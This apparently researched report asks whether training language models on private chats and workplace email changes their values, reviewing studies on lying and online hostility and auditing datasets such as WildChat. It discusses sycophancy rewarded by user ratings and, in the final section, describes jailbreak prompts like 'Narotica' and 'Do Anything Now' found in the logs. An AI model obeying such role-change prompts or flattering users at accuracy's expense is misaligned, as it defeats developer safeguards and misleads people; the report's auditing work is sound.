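# Does training on private conversation rather than public text change a language model's values?

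## What is being compared, and how conversation enters training

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing. For years that collection was mostly public text, meaning writing intended for strangers, such as web pages, news, books and open forum posts. Developers now add private conversation, which each speaker expected only the other party to see. Much of it comes from chat logs, the stored conversations between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have also started to buy emails and workplace messages.

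Most of the argument over training on private conversation concerns the privacy of the people who wrote the messages. A separate question is whether the messages change the model's values. The hypothesis is that they might, because people write differently in public and in private. In public text, people present themselves well because they know that strangers will judge them by it. Some of the decency in that text is performed virtue, moral or agreeable speech shaped by how it will look to an audience. In private the same people are franker, and some of them flatter, pressure and lie to get what they want. A model that learns to predict text may pick up the norms of the people who wrote it, so training on more private conversation may give it different values.

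The hypothesis doesn't specify in which direction the values would change. Frank text could produce a model that tells a user plainly that a business plan is bad, when a model trained on public text would have found something nice to say. Manipulative text could produce a model that is good at guilt trips and willing to use them. The hypothesis could also be wrong for several reasons. People might behave much the same in private as in public, or the datasets that developers can get might not contain the candid or manipulative talk. The model might learn only the manner of private speech, or later training might erase whatever it learned. Nobody seems to have trained two models that are identical except that one got private text and the other public text, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

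In this report, a model's values are the regular pattern in what it endorses, recommends or chooses when a question calls for judgement. This definition does not address whether a model cares about anything. Values are easy to confuse with register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a formal report, a forum argument or an intimate message. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend is on a dating app. One model answers, "It would be advisable to inform her discreetly," and another answers, "ugh, yeah, you have to tell her." The answers differ in register but reflect the same values. A model that recommends keeping quiet and using the secret as leverage has different values, however politely it puts the advice. Training on private conversation will almost certainly change a model's register, but whether it also changes the model's values is an open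 question.

### Three differences inside one comparison

The contrast between private and public text involves three differences: who the audience was, whether the text is dialogue or monologue, and whose words the model learns to produce. Ordinary kinds of text combine these in different ways.

| Text | Expected audience | Form | Whose words the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | Strangers | Monologue | The journalist's |
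| Open forum thread | Strangers | Dialogue | Every poster's |
| Diary | Nobody | Monologue | The diarist's |
| Workplace messages, used as plain text | Colleagues | Dialogue | Every colleague's |
| Chat log, used in the usual way to train an assistant | A chatbot | Dialogue | The chatbot's |

If one model is trained on news and another on chat logs, their training data differ in several ways at once. If the chat-log model then flatters people more, the cause could be the privacy of the conversations, the habit of replying to someone, or the way the chatbot in the logs behaves. Comparing forum threads with workplace messages is fairer because both are dialogue and the model learns every speaker's part, though the topics still differ considerably.

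Chat logs are also an odd kind of private text because one of the two speakers is a program that a company has already trained to be presentable. Even when the user is confessing something, the replies follow that company's idea of good conduct.

The audience and the form are properties of the text, but the developer chooses whose words the model learns to produce, and that choice can reverse what the model learns. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he forgot his sister's birthday dinner and that she is furious. He wants a text message claiming he was in hospital, sad enough to make her regret shouting at him. The chatbot points out that the lie will fail when she asks which hospital, and offers two lines admitting that he forgot.

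If the developer trains a model on the man's turn, the model gets better at writing requests like his, which asks for a lie and specifies its emotional effect. If the developer trains it on the chatbot's turn, the man's message is only the context for the reply, and the model gets better at turning down the lie and offering an honest apology. If the chatbot had instead written the hospital story as ordered, training on its turn would teach the model to help with manipulation, and that lesson would come from the chatbot's compliance rather than from the candid message that prompted it.

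Learning to predict a manipulative speaker also doesn't necessarily make a model manipulative. Models learn to predict the villains in novels, and as far as anyone can tell, this doesn't make them act like villains when they answer users. Experiments are needed to show whether a model adopts the norms of private speakers in its own answers.

### What each stage of training predicts or rewards

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and conversation can enter at any of them.

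Pretraining is the first and largest stage. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) the company illustrates it with a sentence that breaks off: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's early guesses are close to random. After each guess, training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the word that really came next becomes more likely, and repeats this across a huge volume of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has had no training as an assistant. In symbols, training lowers the quantity

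$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability that the model gave it after seeing all the earlier tokens, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it only supplies context. In pretraining $m_t$ is normally 1 everywhere. An email thread or a chat log that enters here is one more document, and the model learns to produce the forgetful brother and the chatbot alike.

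Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given replies to given prompts. The formula stays the same, but developers usually set $m_t$ to 1 only on the reply. The prompts can be users' messages, and the replies can come from an earlier chatbot or from a person hired to write them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a version of the second arrangement, in which human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the answers and "suggest better responses", which Google then uses to improve its models. When a model learns from such a suggestion, the prompt comes from a private conversation, but the target is written by a paid reviewer who knows that an employer will read it. Some developers leave $m_t$ at 1 for the whole conversation, which also trains the model to imitate the user's words.

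In preference optimisation, the model writes replies, people or another model rate them or choose between them, and training makes the preferred replies more likely. Private conversation can supply the prompts here too, as well as the ratings when users press thumbs up or thumbs down. In the invented exchange, the brother may well mark down the honest apology and mark up the hospital story. Ratings like his reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Since preference optimisation doesn't give the model a target text to copy, the model can pick up bad habits from private chats without imitating their wording.

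Emails and work messages are also used in reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods in which a model tries things and training favours the attempts that score well. Gizmodo, relaying a report by Forbes, describes "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces built from old messages, where AI agents practise office tasks. The agent is scored on the task, so it doesn't have to write like the people in the archive, but it does learn what gets results among people who write that way.

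### What companies do with users' chats

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all train on consumer chats by default. The finding comes from a review of 28 of the companies' policy documents by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford. Some of the companies let users opt out and others don't. The terms for the three best-known chatbots are in Google's notice, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

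| Company | Chats on individual accounts | Chats it leaves out of training | What a rating sends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | Temporary chats | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user's setting allows it | Incognito chats | The whole conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years |
| Google | Trains on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Temporary chats | With the setting off, the last 24 hours of chats |

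Anthropic adopted this practice later than the others. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had until October 8, 2025 to make. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That description is more useful for guessing what the data look like, because an opt-out system includes people who never open a settings page.

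Business accounts have different training terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Anthropic's terms for training on chats cover its Free, Pro and Max plans but not its commercial services. Google warns that other terms may apply to work and school accounts. So a complaint about a colleague can end up in training if it is typed into a personal ChatGPT account, but normally not if it is typed into an employer's account.

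These rules also affect how private the training conversations are. A user with something shameful to ask has a reason to open a temporary or incognito chat, and Google tells users not to enter confidential information while activity saving is on. Chats that reach training therefore probably contain somewhat less shameful or confidential material than chats in general. Ratings, however, bring in conversations that somebody liked or disliked enough to press a button, including conversations from people who had opted out.

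Disclosures required by European law partly confirm that companies use the permission they reserve to train on user data. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, using a template with questions about user data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answered yes for interactions with the model and for its other products, and added that it may include its employees' use of internal models. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered no for interactions with the model itself and yes for its other services, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. We can probably infer little from the "no", because OpenAI filed the summary the day before the model went on sale in Europe, when hardly any users had talked to it. Maynard compares the filings in *What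 Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and notes that Meta and xAI also report training on user data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similar statements from Google about Gemini 3 Pro and from the French developer Mistral about Mistral Large 3.

The filings' omissions matter more for the hypothesis. None of these companies gives the share of training data that comes from chats, and they say little about the stage at which it enters training. Anthropic comes closest, mentioning "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but it doesn't specify how much of that data comes from users. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+. King summed up what outsiders can see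 as "very little transparency" in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Researchers who want to study real chat logs have to rely on released collections such as WildChat.

### The market for work messages

Chat logs record people talking to a machine, so developers looking for records of people talking to each other have turned to the data of failed companies. The largest known deal is for the data of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that shut down in May 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that Google won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of $10 million, against $7.5 million from the AI recruiting company Mercor. The archive holds roughly 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program.

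The staff messages are private conversation in the full sense. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, point out that the messages may show staff organising against management or discussing illness, religion and family life, and that nobody who wrote them expected them to leave the setting they were written in. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that sided with the flight attendants' union against the sale, but their claim about what the staff expected is hard to dispute.

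The union dropped its objection on November 9, 2026, after winning concessions, and a judge approved the sale eight days later. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor will check that the rest no longer identifies anyone. These terms protect people's identities but do rather little to the features that the hypothesis depends on. An email with the names removed still shows how a supervisor pressured someone to take an extra shift. Leaving out the disciplinary files removes the formal record of the worst conduct, but quite possibly not the emails that led up to it.

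Smaller archives are sold too. SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, processed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. That is an average of about $10,000 a deal, well below the six-figure prices in Gizmodo's account. In November 2026, WIRED described a "gold rush" for this material and reported that virtually all the data companies claim no personally identifying information goes into the models, in an article that EPIC excerpted under the title *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reported that a bill from Washington state legislators would ban the sale of workplace records, even de-identified ones.

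The Spirit archive contains roughly 45 billion tokens, assuming 300 tokens per email and 30 per Teams message, which are guesses. Google reports more than 10 trillion text tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, so the archive would make up less than half of one percent of a pretraining run that size. It could make up a large part of the training data if Google used it in a later, much smaller stage or to build simulated offices for agents. Google has said only that the data can help improve its products and AI models.

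## Are people more virtuous in public and more candid in private?

Training on a defunct airline's email will do little to a model's values if the staff wrote to each other much as they would have written for strangers. The belief that people are virtuous in public and candid in private combines four claims: public text contains more moral talk, public text is kinder, private talk is more honest, and private talk is more manipulative. Each can be true without the others, though they are easy to accept together because they all fit the picture of a hypocrite who behaves well only when people are watching. A politician can moralise viciously in public, for example, and a friend can lie in private out of kindness.

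Psychologists have gathered evidence on all four, usually while studying something else. They have compared speech with Facebook posts, online argument with face-to-face argument, and phone calls with emails. These comparisons approximate the relevant one, between text written for strangers and text written for one person, and some are closer to it than others.

### How much moral talk there is

The best counts of moral talk come from Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. They first asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality. The average estimate, across several versions of the question, was 21.5%.

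They then checked recordings from a phone app that had automatically saved short clips of the sounds around 542 people at intervals through the day. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcribed clips and marked any moral content, which meant anything about care or harm, fairness or cheating, loyalty or betrayal, authority or subversion, and purity or degradation. They found it in 3.9% of clips. Including general words such as "right" and "wrong" raised the total to 4.7%.

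The third count covered 111,886 Facebook posts from more than 3,600 people. Assistants labelled about 7,000 posts by hand, and the researchers used those to train a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to label the rest. It found moral language in 2.2% of posts.

So people talk about right and wrong much less than they think they do. Atari and colleagues suggest that people overestimate because they easily recall a few memorable occasions, confuse what they said with what they wanted to say, and are tempted to make themselves look good when asked about morality. About 19 in 20 clips contained no moral judgement, which is evidence that private conversation isn't full of it.

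The two lower figures seem to count against the claim that public text contains more moral talk. If people put on virtue for an audience, Facebook posts should contain more of it than private conversation, but they contained about half as much. This difference is weak evidence, though, because people judged the conversation clips and a program judged the posts. The people who labelled posts for the program also agreed with each other less than those who labelled the clips (0.59 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The Facebook count left out the general words, so the fairer comparison is 3.9% for conversation with 2.2% for Facebook. The coders also defined moral content in conversation broadly, counting "I love you too sweet pea" as care and "Ew. That looks disgusting" as degradation, so stricter coding might eliminate the difference.

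A bigger problem is that the Facebook posts weren't very public. The researchers call them private, and chose them over tweets because they suspected that people exaggerate moral rhetoric on platforms where they hope to reach a broad audience. They didn't test that suspicion, which is the claim in question here. The samples were also unusual. The Facebook users came through a website about people's morals, so they probably moralised more than most people. The recorded speakers included cancer patients, people who had just separated from a spouse, and people on a meditation course.

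The published examples suggest that an audience changes the kind of moral talk, whether or not it changes the amount. One Facebook user wishes for "freedom, liberty and justice for all", while a speaker on the recordings tells somebody, "You're already in trouble and you're getting punished tonight." Nearly half of the moral posts concerned fairness and cheating, whereas care was the most common moral concern in conversation. Training on posts would expose a model to stated principles, while training on conversation would more often expose it to people following or breaking principles without naming them. Neither kind of text shows whether speakers act as their words imply, and models too can state values that their behavior doesn't match.

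### Whether public text is kinder

Most readers of comment sections will doubt that public text is kind. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) found little support, in eight studies with 8,434 participants, for the usual explanation that people who are decent face to face turn hostile behind a screen.

In four of the surveys, three in the United States and one in Denmark, Bor and Petersen asked people how often in the past 30 days they had done such things as make political comments that others could take as offensive or threatening. People answered once for online discussion and once for face-to-face discussion. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day), the averages nearly matched: 0.07 in both settings in one American survey, and 0.13 online against 0.16 offline in another. The same people were hostile in both settings, with correlations between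 0.80 and 0.89. People may have wanted their answers to look consistent, so Bor and Petersen also compared those who saw the online questions first with those who saw the offline questions first, and still found no more hostility online. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility* and found in every country that people who are hostile online are also hostile offline. These people also care more about status.

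These are self-reports, and people who bully others may not realize it. The online/offline distinction also differs from the public/private one, since a family group chat is online but private and a town meeting is offline but public. In one of the original experiments, which separated the two, Bor and Petersen asked 1,317 Americans to imagine harsh political comments, each made at a dinner party with five other people, in a private chat group of the same size, at a public town hall, or on a public internet forum. Moving a comment from a private setting to a public one barely changed how offensive or inappropriate people found it, or how common they thought such comments were. If people held public speech to a higher standard of courtesy, they should have judged the public insults more harshly. The experiment measured what people think of insults, not how often they make them, but it is the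 closest thing here to a direct test.

The public internet seems worse than private life partly because more people can see what happens there. In the Danish survey, people's reports of witnessing attacks on strangers were higher online (0.38) than offline (0.17), on the same kind of scale. Their reports of being attacked themselves differed less, at 0.15 online and 0.11 offline.

A small number of people also write a large share of social media posts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), Americans guessed, on average, that about 43% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over an 18-month period. The measured figure was 3.1%, but those accounts wrote a third of all content on the site, toxic or not. The 3.1% figure includes only accounts with a comment that a classifier predicts nine in ten readers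 would find severely toxic. With a threshold of five in ten, the share of accounts rises to 33.1%, much closer to the public's guess. Political content is even more concentrated, according to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), which attributes over 90% of it to 10% of users. Researchers at New York University compare the resulting distortion to a funhouse mirror, and one of them, Jay Van Bavel, discussed it with Yang, Young and Vela in *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*.

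This concentration matters more for a language model than for a survey. A pollster counts each person once, but in pretraining each token counts, so someone who posts all day has far more influence on the model than someone who posts once a month. A model trained on an open forum learns the manners of the forum's heaviest users. Private messages might be spread more evenly across people, since nearly everyone sends them, though an office archive surely has heavy users too.

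The audience can also reward the wrong things. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively. A broader sample of Americans, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets. People writing for an audience write what it rewards, which in online political argument can be contempt. In a survey of Twitter users, Brady also found that readers inferred more outrage from posts than the writers reported feeling. Some of the anger in public text may therefore be performed, just as the virtue is.

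All of this evidence concerns political argument and social media. Developers also train models on recipes, manuals, encyclopaedias and edited news. Most of that text is civil, and these studies don't compare its tone with that of private messages.

### Whether private talk is more honest

There is a decent argument that people save their honest opinions for private conversation. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a community follow a norm that many of them privately reject, because each wrongly believes that the others support it. Public text from such a community would overstate support for the norm. People who admit their doubts probably do so to someone they trust. But fear of disapproval can keep them quiet in private too, in which case private text would not reveal their doubts either.

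Diary studies measure how often people lie, which is a narrower question. For *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), 77 college students and 70 other adults spent a week recording every conversation of ten minutes or more and every lie they told. A lie was any deliberate attempt to mislead someone, except answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" The students recorded about two lies a day, or roughly one in every three interactions. The other adults recorded about one a day, or one in every five. Only seven of the 147 participants recorded no lies. These figures are probably underestimates because participants had to report their own lies, although they were anonymous and could write "rather not say" instead of giving details.

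So private talk contains plenty of lies, and removing the audience doesn't seem to reduce them much. One-to-one conversations made up 61% of the students' interactions and contained 61% of their lies. For the other adults, the figures were 70% and 72%. But DePaulo and Kashy's *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships*, which used the same diaries, found that people told fewer lies per interaction to those they felt closer to. A message to a sister is therefore probably more truthful than one to a supplier, though both are private.

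The lies people told are directly relevant to sycophancy. People lied most often about their feelings and opinions, and nearly always by pretending to be more positive than they were. About a quarter of all lies faked a positive feeling or opinion, while only 3% of the students' lies and 1% of the other adults' faked a negative one. One participant wrote, "Told her her muffins were the best ever." Among students, 26% of lies in one-to-one conversations were about the listener, compared with 18% in larger groups, and the difference was similar among the other adults. With friends, people told relatively more lies to benefit the other person than to benefit themselves. False praise for muffins is the same kind of act as false praise for a business plan, and people seem to give a lot of it in private. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that private conversation will teach a model to give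 blunt feedback. However, a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, so these rates may not apply to what users tell chatbots.

The medium also matters. For *Deception and Design* (2004), Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie had 28 students keep similar diaries for seven days and note the medium of each exchange.

| Medium | Interactions recorded | Lies recorded | Average rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 181 | 66 | 37% |
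| Face to face | 765 | 202 | 27% |
| Instant message | 97 | 27 | 21% |
| Email | 155 | 9 | 14% |

Hancock and colleagues explain the order by three features of the media. Most lies are unplanned and come up in live conversation, a lasting record makes a lie riskier, and it is easier to say that you're working when the other person can't see you. A phone call is live, leaves no record and hides the speaker, whereas email is slow and leaves a record. The result for email rests on nine lies by a small group of students, and the difference between instant messages and face-to-face talk was not statistically significant. David Markowitz later repeated the study with 250 people, as he recounts in the University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*. People again lied most in live media that leave no record, but the differences between media were small, and differences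 between people mattered more.

If the pattern holds at all, the work archives that developers are buying may contain fewer lies than unrecorded phone calls. But people who avoid putting a lie in writing may also avoid writing down a frank opinion of their boss, so the archives could be both more honest and less candid than speech.

These diaries count lies told in exchanges with particular people, so they don't provide a rate of lying in text meant for strangers. Whether private talk is more honest than public text therefore remains unmeasured.

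### Whether private talk is more manipulative

The lie diaries are also the best evidence on manipulation, and they suggest that private life is fairly mild in this respect. DePaulo and colleagues sorted lies by the reasons people gave for them. Self-centred lies outnumbered lies told for someone else's benefit by 45% to 26% among students and 57% to 24% among the other adults. But most of the self-centred lies protected the liar from embarrassment, disapproval or worry. Lies for personal advantage, such as lies to get one's way, get money or dodge chores, made up a little under a fifth of the students' lies and a fifth of the other adults'. That is very roughly one every three days for a student and one every five days for the others. Only 1% to 2% of all lies were meant to annoy or hurt someone.

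DePaulo and colleagues classed some lies too favorably in their diary research. One participant "Lied about cost per square foot" and said the reason was to make money for the company. The researchers use this as an example of a lie told for another's advantage, since the company benefited, but the customer might not have seen it that way. An archive of business email could hold many such lies, which would count as generous under the same method.

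Counting lies also misses much manipulation. A manager who writes, "I thought I could rely on you," to get someone to take a weekend shift may be telling the truth. Guilt trips, threats, sulking and selective flattery needn't involve a false statement, and the diary-keepers had no reason to record the ones that didn't. The diaries are also nearly useless for comparing private talk with public text, because advertisers, propagandists and swindlers manipulate people in public. Unlike someone addressing thousands of strangers, a private manipulator can use what he knows about one person's weak spots. My guess is that private text may therefore contain more personal manipulation without containing more manipulation overall.

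### Candid speech and true speech

A statement is candid if the speaker means it, so a candid statement can still be false. A man might text his brother that the landlord is a crook who will never return the deposit, and sincerely believe it, but get the deposit back on Friday. A hotel's website might call its gloomy rooms "charming", which nobody who works there believes, but still give the correct checkout time. Even if private text were more candid, then, a model trained on it wouldn't necessarily become more accurate. It might learn to state opinions plainly but also pick up mistakes that an editor would have caught.

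The claim that private talk is more honest is the best supported of the four, but only in a narrower form. People lie less to those they are close to, and may confide unpopular opinions to them, but this doesn't extend to every message with a single recipient. The claim that public text is kinder is probably false for political argument online and untested for edited writing. The claim that public text contains more moral talk is unproven, since the one available count points the other way and didn't include text written for strangers. It may still be true of speeches and opinion columns, whose authors make moral arguments as part of their job. There is almost no evidence for or against the claim that private talk is more manipulative.

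A developer who adds ordinary private messages to the training data should therefore expect mostly practical talk with few moral words, some frankness between people who trust each other, and many white lies.

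## What the available conversation datasets contain

Most of the conversation data that researchers can download is between a person and a chatbot rather than between two people, and much of it consists of stories, automated requests and attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. Anyone planning to train on such a collection should first check who wrote each side of the conversations, when they were written, what those people had agreed to, and what the publisher removed. The next step is to count repeated text, chats per person and particular kinds of content.

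### Who wrote the words, and what they agreed to

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from members of the public who got free use of ChatGPT models through Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, in return for letting the researchers publish their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains chats from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users posted chats they wanted others to see, and researchers copied the posts. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), volunteers wrote both the user's questions and the assistant's answers.

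Two older archives record people talking to each other. One contains the mailboxes of about 150 employees, most of them senior managers, at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator published them while investigating the company. The other comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances in private messages and often betray each other. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had players mark each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and had recipients mark whether they believed it.

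| Dataset | Size | Dates | Who wrote the replies | What the writers agreed to | What the publisher took out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first full release | 1,039,785 chats | April 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | Publication, on two consent screens | Personal details that software could detect |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 chats | April to August 2023 | 25 models, most often Vicuna | Terms of use that allow release | Chats with detected personal details |
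| ShareGPT | 94,145 chats in one common copy | In use by March 2023 | ChatGPT | Posting a chat, but not its use in a dataset | Differs between copies |
| OpenAssistant | 46,283 or 66,497 conversations, depending on how one counts branching threads | Published April 2023 | Volunteers | Writing for an open dataset | Spam and deleted messages |
| Enron | About 500,000 emails | Mostly 1999 to 2002 | Colleagues and business contacts | Nothing | Attachments, and some emails at employees' request |
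| Diplomacy | 17,289 messages | Published 2020 | Other players | Taking part in a study | Little or nothing |

In these datasets, the conversations collected with clearer consent tend to be less private. WildChat users had to click through a notice that their data "may be published or shared", so their chats aren't private on a strict definition. The Enron emails were all private when written, but the people who wrote them never consented to their use. ShareGPT falls in between, because its users chose to show a chat to other people but didn't agree to its use as training data.

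However, clicking to accept the agreement is weak evidence of what a user had in mind. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, wonder how many WildChat users read or understood it. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, write that nobody can tell whether users thought they were addressing the chat tool, the model behind it, OpenAI, the researchers or some mixture. WildChat is therefore best treated as partly private. Some users probably forgot about the notice once they started typing, and others may have held back secrets because of it.

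Going by the average lengths that Zhao and colleagues report, chatbots wrote about 60% of the text in WildChat, 76% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 79% in ShareGPT. A developer who adds these logs to pretraining as plain text is therefore mostly adding chatbot prose from 2023. WildChat's users wrote or pasted in roughly 0.8 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the rough estimate for the Spirit Airlines archive. Nearly half of the chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with one version of Vicuna, an open model trained on ShareGPT, which means that many of the replies imitate ChatGPT.

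### Repeated text and heavy users

Conversation datasets can contain many near-duplicate requests. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from the English part of WildChat, reducing it by about a fifth, from 478,498 chats to 384,336.

The later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, has a worse problem, because 39% of it comes from templates. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) defines a template as an identical opening of 500 characters in at least 100 conversations. The ten most common templates make up over 15% of the dataset. The largest, with 200,698 conversations, gives the model the name Zexy and places it in a group chat for players of Blockman Go, an online game. Another 145,547 conversations are requests for descriptions to feed into Midjourney, an image generator, and 44,020 are requests for synthetic data. These conversations come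 from programs using a free service, not from people confiding in a model. If the Zexy program was forwarding messages from the game group, as its instructions suggest, the players who wrote them never saw a consent screen.

Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson analysed only the conversations before that date. Sorting a dataset by opening text and plotting chats per day would reveal the same problem in other logs. Zheng and colleagues found it in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where two of the 20 topic clusters contained many near-identical requests that somebody had probably submitted by script. *WildVis* (2024) presents a free tool for searching and mapping WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also helps reveal the problem. On its maps, the Midjourney requests form a clump in WildChat, and questions about chemistry form one in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

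Even after duplicates are removed, a small number of people can produce a large share of the sessions. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied a filtered part of WildChat that excluded people with three sessions or fewer. The most persistent quarter of the remaining users, 2,032 people, produced 42% of the sessions.

The effect on content is much larger than that figure suggests. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to label the 573,453 English chats in the first release, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 300. The model labeled 34% of the chats as containing requests for fiction. When they kept only one chat per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Among the users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction chats, and one user revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 similar conversations.

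Both percentages are correct, but 7.1% is the better measure of what people do with chatbots, while 34% is the better guide to what a model will learn from the raw log, because heavy users carry extra weight in training here just as they do on forums. A developer can bring the second figure closer to the first by capping the number of chats from each user. WildChat makes this possible by including a scrambled version of each internet address, although one person can have several addresses and an office can share one. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no such field, so nobody outside the project can check it for heavy users or cap their chats.

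### What people disclose

Mireshghallah and colleagues examined 5,000 English WildChat conversations, each from a different internet address. A commercial detector found personal information in over 70% of them, even though Zhao and colleagues had already run software to remove it. Most of what the detector found was names of people and organisations. It couldn't distinguish the name of a user's sister from that of a character in a story, and it sometimes flagged pieces of computer code as web addresses. It found personal information in 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste in whole documents.

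The share of conversations on sensitive topics is a better measure of candour, and Mireshghallah and colleagues put it at almost 15%. This figure still overstates candour somewhat, because their list of sensitive topics includes homework and fan fiction as well as health, sex, money and mental health. A language model assigned the labels, and it was right about 87% of the time on the topics the researchers kept.

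Some of the individual messages are the kind the hypothesis is about. One user had stopped texting his girlfriend after she posted a video with another boy, and asked, "am i in the wrong". Another wanted an apology to a friend whose things he had stolen in the game Minecraft. A model's answers to these messages reflect values, because they can tell the boyfriend that he overreacted or take his side, and the apology can admit the theft or leave it out. In WildChat, the answers came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

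Chat logs also contain some private speech between people. Users who want help with a reply often paste in the texts or emails they are replying to, especially about work and money. How often this happens is unknown. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to count quoted messages but dropped the category because the labels were too unreliable. The people who wrote those messages had no say in their publication, even where the user agreed to it twice.

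### Fiction, toxicity and attempts to manipulate the chatbot

A search for hostile or manipulative talk in these logs quickly turns up fiction. Nearly half of the fiction chats that Gupta and colleagues found were fan fiction, and about a quarter were sexually explicit. When a user writes a blackmailer's lines for a role-play, we learn what the user finds entertaining but very little about how they treat their colleagues. If the user asks the chatbot to write the lines instead, the lines become a training target.

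Toxicity scores combine all of this. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies harmful content, on several datasets, using a random sample of 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Dataset | User turns flagged | Reply turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |

User turns in WildChat are flagged as toxic nearly forty times as often as those in ShareGPT, mainly because WildChat contains more erotica. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of its flagged user turns. People apparently ask for erotica where they are anonymous and don't post the results on a site for sharing. Harassment is more prominent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it appears in 39% of flagged conversations, or about 2% of all conversations.

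The share of messages flagged as toxic also depends on the classifier. A second one, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, but only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. When Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so each tool misses many toxic turns. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful messages that OpenAI's tool had not flagged. An audit should use at least two classifiers and then read a sample of what each one flags.

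The clearest manipulation in the logs is jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into producing what its developer trained it to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat. The most common, "Narotica", tells the chatbot that a model without morals has replaced it, and 211 users pasted it in 3,903 times. The replies to it were toxic in 62% of cases, compared with 16% for the more famous "Do Anything Now". Many users had copied these prompts word for word from the internet, so some of the most manipulative text in this supposedly private log was already public.

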